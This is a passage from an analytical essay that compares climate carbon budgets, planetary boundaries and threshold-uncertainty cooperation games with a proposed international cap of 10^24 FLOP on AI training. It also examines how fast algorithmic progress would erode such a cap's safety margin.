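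Earlier revisions were much larger. The IPCC's 2021 budget for 1.5 °C was about 300 Gt higher than its first, published in 2013, even after adjusting for emissions in between (RealClimate 2021). Forster and colleagues' more recent budget is about 370 Gt lower than the IPCC's 2021 figure, but only 250 Gt of that is CO2 emitted in the meantime. Most of the rest comes from better models of how much warming sulphur pollution has offset.

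In 2021, the carbon budget for an 83% chance of staying below 1.5°C was 200 Gt of CO2 smaller than the budget for a 50% chance. One of the two revisions to the budget was larger than that gap, and the other was more than 100 Gt. The stated probabilities overstated the certainty because they included only the uncertainty in warming per tonne of CO2 and treated the rest of the calculation as known.

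Some of the omitted uncertainties are large. Forster and colleagues estimate human-caused warming at 1.24 °C, with a range of 1.0 to 1.5 °C. In the calculation above, warming of 1.0 °C would leave about 670 Gt, while 1.5 °C would mean that the budget ran out years ago. The budget also assumes that by 2050 people will roughly halve methane emissions and cut sulphur dioxide by about 80%. It could be around 200 Gt larger or smaller, depending on how far they cut these and other non-CO2 emissions. When Forster and colleagues include the omitted uncertainties, the budget for a high chance of staying below the lowest limits becomes negative, so meeting those limits would require removing CO2 from the air.

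The budgets are still useful. Scientists publish the calculation and what it leaves out, and they can correct the estimate every year because they can measure emissions and temperature. But anyone who copies the method should expect the stated odds to be too optimistic, even where the underlying science is strong.

### The limit and the tipping points

The 1.5 °C limit is a political target. At the Paris climate talks in 2015, governments agreed to keep warming "well below" 2 °C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5 °C. Nothing in the climate is known to change suddenly at exactly 1.5 °C. Crossing a climate tipping point might trigger a catastrophe, but scientists can only estimate the range of temperatures in which each one lies.

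The best-known estimates of the temperature thresholds for climate tipping points are in *Exceeding 1.5 °C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points* (2022), in which David Armstrong McKay and colleagues combined evidence from past climates, observations and models. The *Global Tipping Points Report 2025*, led by researchers at the University of Exeter, later lowered the range for warm-water coral reefs.

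| System | Estimated range | Central estimate | Share of the range below 1.5 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenland ice sheet | 0.8–3.0 °C | 1.5 °C | 32% |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 1.0–3.0 °C | 1.5 °C | 25% |
| Warm-water corals, 2022 estimate | 1.0–2.0 °C | 1.5 °C | 50% |
| Warm-water corals, 2025 estimate | 1.0–1.5 °C | 1.2 °C | 100% |

Human-caused warming reached 1.37 °C in 2025, so the world has probably passed the tipping point for corals. A carbon budget for 1.5 °C leaves them no safety margin, because the whole range of the newer estimate for their tipping point is at or below that limit.

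The chance of crossing an ice sheet's threshold at a given level of warming depends on the prior for where that threshold lies. If Greenland's threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in its estimated range, warming of 1.5 °C has a 32% chance of crossing it. If the threshold is instead equally likely to lie above or below the central estimate of 1.5 °C, the chance is 50%. An 83% chance of staying below 1.5 °C is therefore very different from an 83% chance of saving the ice sheet. The absence of visible collapse would not be reassuring either, because an ice sheet can take centuries or millennia to melt after crossing its threshold.

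The budget does protect against crossing thresholds at higher temperatures. Armstrong McKay and colleagues put the threshold for most of the East Antarctic ice sheet at 5 °C or more, so a world that kept to 1.5 °C would be well below it. Keeping to 1.5 °C instead of 2 °C would also avoid nearly a quarter of the range in which Greenland's threshold may lie. A single limit has to serve for all thresholds, and it can leave a wide margin from one but none from another.

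Exceeding the budget is also easier to undo than crossing a tipping point. If people exceeded it slightly and then removed the excess CO2 from the air, the temperature would probably return to about what it would have been otherwise. Forster and colleagues warn that this holds less well for large excesses. A melted ice sheet would not return as quickly, although ice sheets melt so slowly that a brief overshoot might do them little lasting harm.

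A carbon budget also limits total emissions but not how quickly they occur. *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change*, a 2026 paper on the Atlantic current system that carries heat northwards, is about the danger that a system loses its stable state because conditions change too quickly for it to adjust. Two emission paths could therefore use the same budget and have different results.

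The 1.5 °C budget has failed to limit behaviour. Portfolio reports that the United Nations Environment Programme now considers it impossible to stay below 1.5 °C without a substantial overshoot, and puts the chance of staying below 2 °C under current policies at 6%. This failure to act on the calculation doesn't count against the calculation, but it does mean that the margin was never put into practice.

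### When the budget itself is unknown

A planner could base a carbon budget on the tipping point instead of a political target. Peter Tankov and Tiziano De Angelis do this in *Climate risks, tipping points and emission reduction*. In their model, people don't know how much CO2 they can emit before reaching a tipping point, and they can't be sure whether they have already crossed it because the measurements are noisy. They are reluctant to cut emissions before the tipping point, but they fear the physical damage after it.

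The best policy depends on how much of the budget seems to remain and how likely people think it is that they have crossed the threshold. Tankov and De Angelis find that periods of strong climate policy should alternate with periods of weak policy as the public's perception of the danger changes, so emissions should not fall along a smooth path.

This is a plausible account of how governments behave, but the policy is optimal only for people who regard cuts as a burden until they think the tipping point has passed. A safety margin is supposed to overcome that attitude. If crossing the threshold meant extinction, strong policy would start too late to help anyone. The model does show what to expect from a public that responds to perceived danger when the evidence is noisy. A few reassuring readings could lead it to relax a limit even though the threshold had not moved.

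### A margin for fish stocks

Fisheries scientists compute a margin from measured error more directly. For many stocks, the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea, which advises governments on catches in the North Atlantic, estimates a collapse level, below which the fish may no longer reproduce well enough to recover. It then sets a higher, precautionary level by multiplying that estimate by exp(1.645 × σ), where σ is the error in estimating the size of the stock on a logarithmic scale. The number 1.645 comes from the bell curve and leaves a 5% chance that a stock estimated at the precautionary level is really below the collapse level. An error of 0.2, or roughly 20%, gives a multiplier of about 1.4, so if the collapse level is 100,000 tonnes, managers should act when the estimated stock falls below about 139,000 tonnes. Doubling the error to 0.4 raises the multiplier to 1.9.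 The formula is simple because scientists have years of catches and surveys from which to estimate the error, but it treats the collapse level itself as known, so the 5% is also wrong if that level is badly wrong.

### Training computation as a budget

Training computation is the obvious candidate for an AI budget, and a regulator can count it much as scientists count tonnes of CO2. It is harder to determine whether computation has a consistent relationship to the danger.

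In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls along a smooth curve as training computation grows. Each tenfold increase in computation reduced the loss by about 11%. This relation resembles the one between CO2 and temperature, and it held over a very large range.

But the curve describes one way of training models, and better algorithms keep changing it, whereas a tonne of CO2 will cause about as much warming in 2030 as it does today. If carbon behaved like computation in the earlier example, where the amount needed for a given result falls by two-thirds each year, a budget of 130 Gt would shrink to 43 Gt within a year even if nobody emitted anything.

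Computation also doesn't add up the way carbon does. Warming depends on total global emissions, regardless of which factories produce them, but ten separate training runs don't produce a model as capable as one run ten times larger. A FLOP limit therefore has to apply mainly to each run, which makes it more like a speed limit than a budget. Total computation may still matter indirectly, because researchers use many small runs to find better methods.

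Developers can also make a finished model more capable by giving it tools, training it further on specific tasks or letting it compute for longer before it answers. Like methane in the carbon calculation, these additions increase the danger without appearing in the main count. Climate scientists can convert methane's effect into degrees of warming and subtract it, with a roughly known error. A regulator could count the further training, but has no agreed way to convert tools or longer computation into an equivalent amount of training.

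An error that would halve or double a carbon budget would change a computation budget far more, because AI capability seems to grow by a fixed amount with each tenfold increase in computation. Suppose today's best model scores 80 on a capability scale and the danger starts at 100. If each tenfold increase adds 10 points, developers could safely use almost 100 times today's computation. If it actually adds 20 points, they would cross the threshold at 10 times, and if it adds only 5, they would cross it at 10,000 times.

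The fisheries formula gives a similar result. Suppose a regulator's central estimate of the dangerous amount of computation had an error of a factor of ten. To have a 95% chance of staying below the threshold, the regulator would have to set the limit 44 times lower than the estimate. If the error were a factor of 100, the limit would have to be nearly 2,000 times lower. Margins this large are not absurd when the threshold is so uncertain. But the regulator would have to guess the error, because there are no past collapses from which to measure it.

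The example also hides the fact that nobody knows which score on its 0-to-100 scale is dangerous. Similarly, a carbon budget doesn't show how many degrees of warming would trigger a tipping point, but scientists can partly estimate this from past warm periods, when ice sheets melted. AI has no comparable record. A lower loss shows that a model predicts text better, but concluding that people could lose control of it takes at least two more inferences.

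The first carbon budgets were also poor, and regulators could likewise start with a rough FLOP limit and revise it every year. Revision would help account for better algorithms, because researchers can test how much computation a given result now requires. It would help much less with locating the threshold, because no existing test measures how close AI is to the point where people lose control. Climate scientists can correct their budgets because they can measure, in hundredths of a degree, how close the temperature is to 1.5 °C.

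## Planetary boundaries

The 1.5 °C limit is a political target, and the threshold for coral reefs probably lies below it. In *Planetary Boundaries* (2009), Rockström, Steffen and colleagues tried to base limits on the thresholds themselves. They identified nine processes that help keep the planet in the stable state of the Holocene, the past 10,000 years, and proposed numerical limits for seven of them, including carbon dioxide, fresh water and the loss of species. They did not know where the danger begins for most of these, so they needed a rule for setting limits without that knowledge.

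### The placing rule

The method has three steps:

1. Choose a control variable, meaning a quantity that people can measure and influence, such as the concentration of CO2 in the air.
2. Estimate the zone of values in which the threshold may lie.
3. Put the boundary at the safe end of the zone. For anything that becomes more dangerous as it rises, this is the lower end.

People choose where to set a boundary, unlike a threshold, which exists regardless of what they want. Rockström and colleagues accept that this choice depends on how much risk a society is willing to take.

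If the threshold certainly lies inside the zone of uncertainty, a planner who stops at the boundary goes as far as possible without taking any risk. Maximin would give the same limit. Under both rules, the limit depends only on where the zone begins, not on the gains from going further or the odds within the zone.

### Carbon dioxide

The evidence for the CO2 boundary comes from the distant past, when the planet was largely free of ice until the concentration fell to about 450 parts per million (ppm), give or take 100. Rockström and colleagues therefore drew the zone of uncertainty from 350 to 550 ppm and put the boundary at the lower end. The concentration in 2009 was already 387 ppm.

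A 2015 update led by Will Steffen kept the carbon dioxide boundary at 350 ppm but lowered the top of the zone of uncertainty from 550 ppm to 450 ppm. This makes the same boundary look less cautious. It allows a rise of 70 ppm from the pre-industrial level of 280 ppm, which is about 41% of the rise to the new top of the zone, compared with about 26% of the rise to the original top.

The revision did make exceeding the boundary look more dangerous. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in the zone, the chance that a concentration of 387 ppm had crossed it was 18.5% under the 2009 zone and 37% under the 2015 zone. For today's concentration of more than 420 ppm, the chance under the 2015 zone is at least 70%.

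The threshold may lie below 350 ppm, because "give or take 100" describes an error, and errors can be larger than expected. If the error follows a bell curve and the range covers two-thirds of the possibilities, there is a 16% chance that the threshold lies below 350 ppm. If the range covers 95% of them, the chance is 2.5%. To reduce the chance that the threshold lies below the boundary to 1%, the boundary would have to be about 220 ppm in the first case and about 330 ppm in the second.

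A boundary of 220 ppm would be absurd, because the ice sheets survived for thousands of years at around 280 ppm. Ruling out every threshold below 280 ppm reduces the 16% chance to 12%. The method therefore depends heavily on the Holocene, which supplies a level that people know from long experience to be safe. The past record is an imperfect guide to the threshold, because an ice sheet that formed at one concentration may survive at a somewhat higher one.

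### The lower end when evidence is thin

The other boundaries have weaker foundations. The table gives some of the values from 2009.

| Process | Boundary | Far end of the zone | Level at the time | Global threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CO2 in the air | 350 ppm | 550 ppm | 387 ppm | Several within the climate system |
| Ocean acidification (aragonite saturation, compared with pre-industrial) | 80% | 70% | 84% | Likely |
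| Phosphorus reaching the oceans | 10 times the natural rate | 100 times | 8–9 times | Probable, timing very uncertain |
| Fresh water consumed | 4,000 km³ a year | 6,000 km³ | 2,600 km³ | Regional only |
| Land used for crops | 15% | 20% | 12% | Unlikely |
| Extinctions per million species a year | 10 | 100 | At least 100 | Local and regional |

Even when scientists understand a threshold well, they still have to choose how far from it to set the boundary. The shells of many sea creatures start to dissolve when aragonite saturation, a measure of the water's chemistry, falls below 1. The pre-industrial average was 3.44, and the boundary is 80% of that, or about 2.75. Rockström and colleagues call this value subjective. They set it so far above 1 because polar waters will reach 1 long before the average does, and because corals suffer well before their skeletons dissolve.

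One model suggests that a sustained flow of phosphorus into the oceans only 20% above the natural rate could have been enough to deprive them of oxygen in the past. Rockström and colleagues nevertheless set the boundary at ten times the natural rate, because the oceans respond so slowly that a catastrophe should be more than a thousand years away. The margin comes from a judgement about how far ahead people should look.

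The 2009 planetary boundaries paper calls its nitrogen boundary "a first guess only". The boundary limits the nitrogen that industry and farming take from the air to 35 million tonnes a year. The paper's text describes this as about a quarter of the then-current human total, but its table describes it as about a quarter of what natural ecosystems on land take. The 2015 update raised the boundary, which marks the safe end of the zone of uncertainty, by 77% to 62 million tonnes.

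The extinction boundary is ten times a natural rate of about one species per million each year. No evidence shows that ten times is safe and twenty is not. Rockström and colleagues say that science cannot yet provide a proper measure, so they offer the extinction rate as a temporary substitute. A round multiple of a natural rate is a reasonable way to stay close to a known safe state, but it does not estimate where danger starts. Legal Planet's *How useful are “planetary boundaries”?* (2009) called one of the boundaries "a complete shot in the dark" and objected to presenting it as a firm limit.

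### The revisions

In 2009 Rockström and colleagues judged that humanity had crossed three of the boundaries. The 2015 update added land conversion, bringing the number to four. Richardson, Steffen and colleagues (2023), in *Earth beyond six of nine planetary boundaries*, raised the number to six and found ocean acidification close to its limit. In 2025 the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research counted ocean acidification as the seventh boundary crossed.

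Each boundary lies at the safe end of its zone of uncertainty, so crossing seven boundaries does not mean that seven catastrophes have occurred. The count may still understate the danger, because crossing one boundary can bring another threshold closer, and each original boundary was set on the assumption that none of the others had been crossed. With seven crossed, the same method would produce tighter limits for nearly all of them.

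People can also return to the safe side of a boundary. The framework's founders say the world crossed the ozone boundary in the late 1980s and came back after governments phased out the chemicals that deplete ozone.

The 2023 update's treatment of synthetic chemicals is relevant to AI. There are too many of these chemicals, with too many unknown effects, for anyone to estimate a danger zone, so the update set the boundary at zero for chemicals released without adequate safety testing. This replaced the usual rule for placing a boundary with a burden of proof like Taleb's.

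The biodiversity boundary has changed most. One measure introduced in 2015 compares the abundance of wild species with their abundance in undisturbed habitat. Its boundary is 90%, and the zone of uncertainty extends down to 30%. *Non-linear changes in modelled terrestrial ecosystems subjected to perturbations* describes this range as too wide to be much use for policy. Much of the world's land may already be below 90%, yet most ecosystems still function, so either the harm is slow to appear or 90% is too cautious.

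### Boundaries without thresholds

Montoya, Donohue and Pimm (2018) argue in *Planetary Boundaries for Biodiversity* that the biodiversity boundary is bad science that leads to bad policy. They argue that nobody has shown why a high global extinction rate should cause a sudden collapse. About 1,500 years ago, Polynesian settlers in Hawaii wiped out so many species that the global extinction rate for that decade would have been exceptional, but no global collapse followed.

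They also fear that people who believe they are safe within a limit may feel free to do harm up to it. If scientists announce that the world has crossed a boundary and nothing visible happens, the public may stop trusting them. In Europe, advisers who wanted to keep forests from reaching a tipping point in timber production recommended planting hardier trees and thinning the woods, which endangers old forests and the species that depend on them.

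As soon as the article by Montoya and colleagues appeared online, Rockström, Katherine Richardson and Steffen replied in the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *A fundamental misrepresentation of the Planetary Boundaries framework* (2017). They say that a boundary is not a tipping point, that they assume most of the nine processes have no global threshold, and that they never claimed one for biodiversity. They add that the fear of complacency would apply equally to targets that Montoya and colleagues praise, such as protecting 17% of the world's land.

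The 2009 paper supports the reply on the main point, because it distinguishes boundaries from thresholds and says that land use, for example, has no known global threshold. But it also introduces all nine boundaries as a way to reduce the risk of crossing "critical thresholds", so the critics' reading is understandable. In *Why a Planetary Boundary, If It Is Not Planetary*, Montoya and colleagues quote the founders' comparison of a tipping point to a cliff and a boundary to a fence near it. They find the comparison unhelpful and complain that the new biodiversity measures lack clear units. Rockström, Richardson and Steffen (2018), in *A doubly frustrating exchange*, answer that the 2015 update defines every term. Pimm, Davies and Gittleman have since renewed the criticism in *Science Advances*, calling the changing biodiversity boundaries misleading and harmful to conservation.

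The reply creates a problem for anyone who wants to borrow the method, because without a threshold the safety margin needs another justification. Suppose each step on a scale from 0 to 100 brings a gain of 1, and the damage done by each step rises steadily from 0 at the start to 1 at step 50 and 2 at step 100. The best place to stop is step 50, where the next step does as much harm as good. Going ten steps too far produces a net loss equal to the gain from just one step. There may still be strong reasons to limit gradual harm, but the special reason for a wide margin, that one more step could lose everything, no longer applies.

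### A search across thousands of field studies

*Thresholds for ecological responses to global change do not emerge from empirical data* (Hillebrand, Donohue and colleagues, 2020) is the largest test of whether ecosystems have detectable thresholds. Two of the critics, Montoya and Ian Donohue, co-wrote it. The team used 4,601 measurements from field experiments and observational studies, in 36 groups. Each group covered one kind of pressure, such as warming, fertiliser or the loss of predators, at many strengths. Each measurement showed how far the pressure had changed some function of an ecosystem, such as plant growth.

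Hillebrand and colleagues applied three tests to every group:

- **Whether the response changed as the pressure grew.** It did in 23 of the 36 groups.
- **Whether the responses became much more or less varied as the pressure grew.** If some ecosystems have crossed a threshold and others have not, their responses should spread out. The variation changed significantly in eight groups, but in two of these it shrank, and in three it grew only at the very highest pressure. That left three groups consistent with a threshold, one of which was the effect of warming on corals.
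- **Whether the responses fell into two separate clusters,** as they would if ecosystems switched between two states. This happened in none of the groups.

Large responses were also common under weak pressure. Hillebrand and colleagues conclude that a safe operating space probably can't be calculated from data.

They tested their methods on simulated data and found that modest random variation was enough to hide existing thresholds. Most of the experiments were also short, rarely lasting more than tens of generations of the organisms involved. The study is therefore good evidence that thresholds are hard to find, but much weaker evidence that they don't exist.

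Lade, Wang-Erlandsson and colleagues (2021) make the related objection in *Empirical pressure-response relations can benefit assessment of safe operating spaces* that combined data can hide the thresholds of individual ecosystems. Ten lakes might each turn from clear to murky at a sharp threshold, but if the thresholds differ, the combined data will show a gradual decline. Researchers have documented abrupt changes in many individual ecosystems, and *Measuring components of ecological resilience in long-term ecological datasets* points to sediment records of ecosystems that reorganised in the distant past. Lade and colleagues add that a safe limit need not depend on a threshold, since people can also decide how much gradual change is acceptable.

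In idw's *Are tipping points suitable concepts for developing environmental policies?* (2020), Hillebrand warns that people who wait for a clear tipping point will overlook small changes that add up. This is a sound argument for acting early, but it doesn't show where to set a limit. None of the field studies could test for a threshold in a system as large as an ice sheet, so they weaken the case for the biodiversity boundary more than the case for the CO2 boundary.

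### Paying to avoid a shared loss

A well-placed limit is useful only if people keep to it. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg (2012) studied this with games played for real money. Groups could cooperate to avoid a catastrophe when they knew where the threshold was. Uncertainty about the catastrophe's severity did little harm to cooperation, but uncertainty about the threshold's location destroyed it. According to Science News' *Game theory suggests current climate negotiations won't avert catastrophe*, groups that knew the threshold almost always did enough to avoid the catastrophe.

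Their 2014 experiment varied the amount of uncertainty. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, describe its design:

1. Ten players form a group, and each receives €31.
2. Each player can buy up to ten weak chips at €0.10 and ten strong chips at €1. The chips stand for cuts in emissions.
3. Every chip that anyone buys pays €0.05 to each of the ten players.
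4. If the group's total falls short of the threshold, every player loses €15.

Players first propose a target for the group and pledge their own contributions, but neither is binding. When they know that the threshold is 150, they can reach it by each buying ten weak chips and five strong ones. Each then finishes with €32.50, compared with €16 if nobody buys anything. A player who secretly withheld one strong chip would save €1 but lose €15.05. Barrett writes in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that "nature herself enforces an agreement" in such a situation, because even selfish players do better by contributing once the others are.

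Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200. Within that range, one more chip reduces the chance of catastrophe by 1 percentage point. This is worth €0.15 to the buyer (1% of €15), plus the €0.05 that every chip pays. A strong chip costs €1 but brings its buyer only €0.20. It is worth €2 to the whole group, so all ten players would be better off if everyone bought strong chips, but no individual has a selfish reason to buy one.

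When the range is narrower, each chip reduces the risk by more. The table compares this calculation with the results of the five versions of the game, each played by ten groups.

| Threshold | Value to the buyer of one more chip | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05 if it completes the total | 80% |
| 145–155 | €1.55 | 40% |
| 140–160 | €0.80 | 0% |
| 135–165 | €0.55 | 0% |
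| 100–200 | €0.20 | 0% |

The value equals the €1 price of a strong chip when the range is about 16 chips wide. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg predicted that groups would cooperate when the range was narrower than such a dividing line and fail when it was wider, and the results broadly match. The percentages are rough because each version had only ten groups, and the 40% also shows that people do not always cooperate when they have good reason to.

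Hurlstone and colleagues tested whether better information could help groups that started out uncertain about the threshold for a catastrophe. Groups of six players with $40 each contributed money over ten rounds. If a group's total fell short of a threshold somewhere between $0 and $240, a catastrophe cost the players 90% of their remaining money. Halfway through, some groups learned that the threshold was between $108 and $132. These groups cooperated more and had fewer catastrophes, though the improvement was not reliable. Learning that the threshold was between $84 and $156 did not have this effect.

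### Agreeing on a precautionary line

An obvious remedy is to ignore the uncertainty and agree on the safe end of the zone. In the game with a threshold between 100 and 200, the group would buy all 200 chips. Each player would finish with €30, only €2.50 less than if the group had known the threshold to be 150, with no risk of catastrophe.

Each player has an incentive to break the agreement. A player who withholds one strong chip misses the agreed line but usually causes no catastrophe, and gains €0.80 on average. If all ten players withhold all their strong chips, catastrophe is practically certain and each finishes with €20. Hurlstone and colleagues report that in games like this with an uncertain threshold, players pledge less than they propose and then contribute less than they pledge.

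Lade and colleagues are more hopeful, citing experiments with Colombian fishers in which knowing that a threshold existed was enough to make people avoid it. They also cite Barrett and Dannenberg's 2012 study as evidence that awareness of a threshold helps negotiators cooperate, but in that study it helped only when participants knew where the threshold was. Hurlstone and colleagues review research in which an uncertain threshold produced more cooperation than no threshold, though often not enough to avert the catastrophe.

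An agreed line can give people something to enforce. In the game, a fine of slightly more than €0.80 for each missing strong chip would make it cheaper to comply than to cheat, but someone would have to be able to count the chips and collect the fine. In an article on Science 2.0, Barrett suggests that climate negotiators consider trade restrictions or technology standards instead of relying on fear of a threshold.

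A larger loss would also help sustain cooperation. If missing the threshold cost €150 instead of €15, one more chip would be worth €1.55 to its buyer even when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200. Players who expected others to contribute, at least, could then keep cooperating despite wide uncertainty. Extinction is a far larger loss than any sum in these experiments, so Barrett and Dannenberg's results do not prove that cooperation on AI would fail. But their players all agreed on the odds. An AI company that thinks the threshold is remote, or doubts it exists, would see little benefit to itself in stopping.

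### A lower end for AI

Regulators could apply the planetary boundaries rule for placing limits to AI by choosing a measure such as training computation, estimating the zone in which the catastrophic threshold may lie, and setting the limit at the lower end of that zone. Scher and colleagues' proposed cap of 10^24 FLOP follows the same rule. The rule is difficult to apply because people who disagree about AI disagree mainly about where the lower end is.

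On the earlier capability scale, today's best model scores 80 and each tenfold increase in computation adds 10 points. Suppose two experts agree that the threshold is no higher than 100, but one thinks it could be as low as 81 and the other thinks it is at least 95. The placing rule gives them limits of 81 and 95, and the higher limit allows 25 times as much computation. Research proving that the threshold is no higher than 97 would change neither limit, just as lowering the top of the CO2 zone by 100 ppm left the boundary where it was. Only evidence about the lower end would change the limits, and Yudkowsky and Soares's range begins almost at the present level.

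When Earth scientists cannot find the lower end of the range where a threshold might lie, they can use Holocene conditions as a baseline. AI developers have no comparable baseline because they replace each generation of models within months. Half a year without a catastrophe at a given level of capability is much weaker evidence of safety than millennia at a given concentration of CO2, especially if the harm from AI could take years to appear.

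## A proposed cap on AI training at 10^24 FLOP

Scher and colleagues drafted their agreement in November 2025 for the United States and China to sign first and other countries to join later. Its main limits are these:

- **New training runs above 10^24 FLOP** would be illegal.
- **New runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP** would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, who would see the training code and data.
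- **Runs below 10^22 FLOP** would need no permission.
- **Models that already exist** could stay in use, even if their training took far more than 10^24 FLOP. Nobody could give one of them more than 10^23 FLOP of further training.

A training run at the cap cost about a million dollars in 2025. Sixteen H100s, the NVIDIA chips that the draft uses as its unit of computing power, would take two years to complete one, but only a week to reach 10^22 FLOP. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement puts about 30 of them above 10^25. A technical body could change the limits unless the United States or China vetoed the change, and it could make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

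### Reasons for a cap below the frontier

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains the numbers. MIRI would prefer to limit capability directly, but nobody can test a model before training it, and a dangerous model might be impossible to contain afterwards. Developers can estimate a run's computation in advance, so MIRI proposes capping that instead.

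Deciding how much computation to allow is harder. MIRI wants the world to have the most advanced AI it can without substantially increasing catastrophic risk, but admits that nobody knows where that point is.

The team also says that today's frontier models "aren't yet dangerous in the relevant sense", but it proposes a cap far below them partly because the dangerous level may be close. AI companies have said they cannot rule out that their models would help novices make biological weapons, and MIRI finds it plausible that AI could do frontier AI research by itself within a couple of years. The team compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to slam on the brakes.

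A braking car stops ahead of where the driver hit the brakes, so the comparison with braking doesn't fully explain a cap below the largest run so far. The other reason is that algorithms improve. If the cap were equal to the largest run, developers could repeat that run with better methods and get a stronger model. A cap below the frontier works more like a braking distance, because new models start out behind the existing ones and better methods take time to close the gap. Meanwhile, people keep the old models. This fits the resource models' result that levels already reached safely remain safe if crossing the threshold would cause catastrophe immediately.

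MIRI calls its proposed cap a gamble that nobody could train a superintelligence with 10^24 FLOP and the algorithms available when the agreement begins. It also gambles on a lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP, because someone who had secretly found better algorithms could use them below that threshold without inspection.

### How long the margin lasts

As of September 2025, the largest published estimate for a single training run was about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 500 times the cap. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor r every year, a run at the cap could match the model from that run after log(500)/log(r) years.

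| Yearly fall in computation needed | Time until the gap closes | Gap left after one year | Gap left after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 5.7 years | 167-fold | 56-fold |
| 6 times | 3.5 years | 83-fold | 14-fold |
| 16 times | 2.2 years | 31-fold | 2-fold |
| 60 times | 1.5 years | 8-fold | none |

MIRI imagined that the agreement would take effect one to two years after its proposal. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a two-year wait would shrink the margin to one-ninth of its original size before the cap applied. If efficiency grows 60-fold each year, the first training run allowed after the same wait could already produce a model that outperforms the largest model of September 2025. The margin has now been shrinking for about a year.

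The lowest of these rates comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, who used models from 2012 to 2023. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) examines models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of ability, it fits a line to the decline in the least training computation used to reach that level. The median line gives 16 times a year, and an average of the lines, weighted by judgement, gives 60. The author forecast about 20 times for the following year, with an 80% range from 2 to 200. Across that range, a 500-fold gap could last anywhere from fourteen months to nine years.

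Independent estimates are hardly more precise. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from the newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, gives a guess of 10 times a year, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. Fitting lines to only a handful of models each can produce absurd results, such as 30,000 times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also gets a median of about 10 from direct comparisons, but these range from 2 to 400 and the paper calls the method quite unreliable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2 to 6. A rate of 10 times a year would close the gap in 2.7 years.

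These rates may exaggerate the danger in one respect, because they measure how quickly later developers match an ability that someone has already achieved. One way to catch up is distillation, training a small model to imitate a larger one. In an early case that Epoch AI describes, the copy kept 97% of the original's ability with 3% of the computation. Under the agreement, developers could still copy the frontier models of September 2025, but copying seems unlikely to take them far beyond those models. If MIRI is right that those models are safe, reproducing them with less computation would not cause the catastrophe that the cap is meant to prevent. The table therefore shows how long new models would stay behind the September 2025 frontier. A capped run could take much longer to become dangerous, depending on how far above that frontier the threshold lies.

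A cap might also slow the algorithmic progress that erodes the safety margin. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that most of the measured efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 could come from two changes that help more as training runs get larger. One was the move from an older type of neural network to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. In the experiments, the transformer needed about 6 times less computation than the older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. If efficiency gains depend on training runs growing, they should shrink once a cap stops that growth.

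That would greatly strengthen the case for a cap, but the evidence is thin. The paper's experiments went no higher than 10^18 FLOP, and it extrapolates from there to 10^23. Epoch AI also points out that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training computation, probably because of better data. A cap would not reliably stop that kind of progress.

Waiting has another drawback that the table leaves out. The computation used for the largest runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If that continued for two years, the largest run would be 12,500 times the cap. The margin would look 25 times wider on paper, but better algorithms would have made a run at the cap more dangerous, and the models that people were allowed to keep would be more dangerous too. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) combines cheaper chips, higher spending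 and better algorithms into roughly tenfold annual growth in effective computation, which is the amount the old methods would have needed to get the same results. On the earlier capability scale, today's best model scores 80, each tenfold increase adds 10 points, and danger starts at 100, so two years of such growth would bring the frontier to the threshold before the agreement began.

### Why the agreement restricts research

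Because better algorithms would let developers train more capable models without exceeding the cap, the agreement would also prohibit or control research into more capable general-purpose AI, more efficient training and better AI chips. Inspectors would allow monitored runs to use only methods on an approved list. Scher and colleagues say they dislike restricting research but give three reasons for doing so.

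A cap of 10^24 FLOP would permit more capable AI over time, because the computation that a given ability requires is steadily declining. Progress also sometimes jumps. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate, and another such invention might come with little warning. Someone might also find a way to build AI with far fewer chips than present methods need, which would make a FLOP cap useless.

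The technical body could instead keep lowering the cap, but not for long. If it cut the cap to a third of its previous level every year, the cap would fall from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP in just over four years. Scher and colleagues set their monitoring threshold at 10^22 so that hobbyists would not cross it by accident. Further cuts would eventually mean policing home computers, which the team considers both difficult and wrong.

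The proposed halt is intended to be able to last for decades, which would require very effective research restrictions. A 500-fold gap would last thirty years only if the computation needed fell by a factor of no more than 1.23 a year. After a two-year delay with progress at the historical rate, that limit would be 1.14. The restrictions would therefore have to stop most progress for a generation, in a field with thousands or perhaps tens of thousands of capable researchers. Peter Barnett, who co-wrote the agreement, accepts that the cap depends on these restrictions. He writes in *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) that any restraint lasting more than a few months would probably need some limits on research.

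Barnett also warns that rules for human researchers would achieve far less once AI systems could do the research. The agreement lets people keep using old models, so the cap would have come too late if one of those models could already automate AI research. This danger makes the delay before the agreement enters into force more serious.

### Braking in fog

The driver analogy is persuasive mainly because falling off a cliff is obviously worse than arriving late, and much less because of the fog. Suppose the earlier scale from 0 to 100, with its even prior, is a road in miles, and D is the harm from the fall. Under the stopping rule, the driver should brake at once only if D is at least 100, the value of the whole road ahead.

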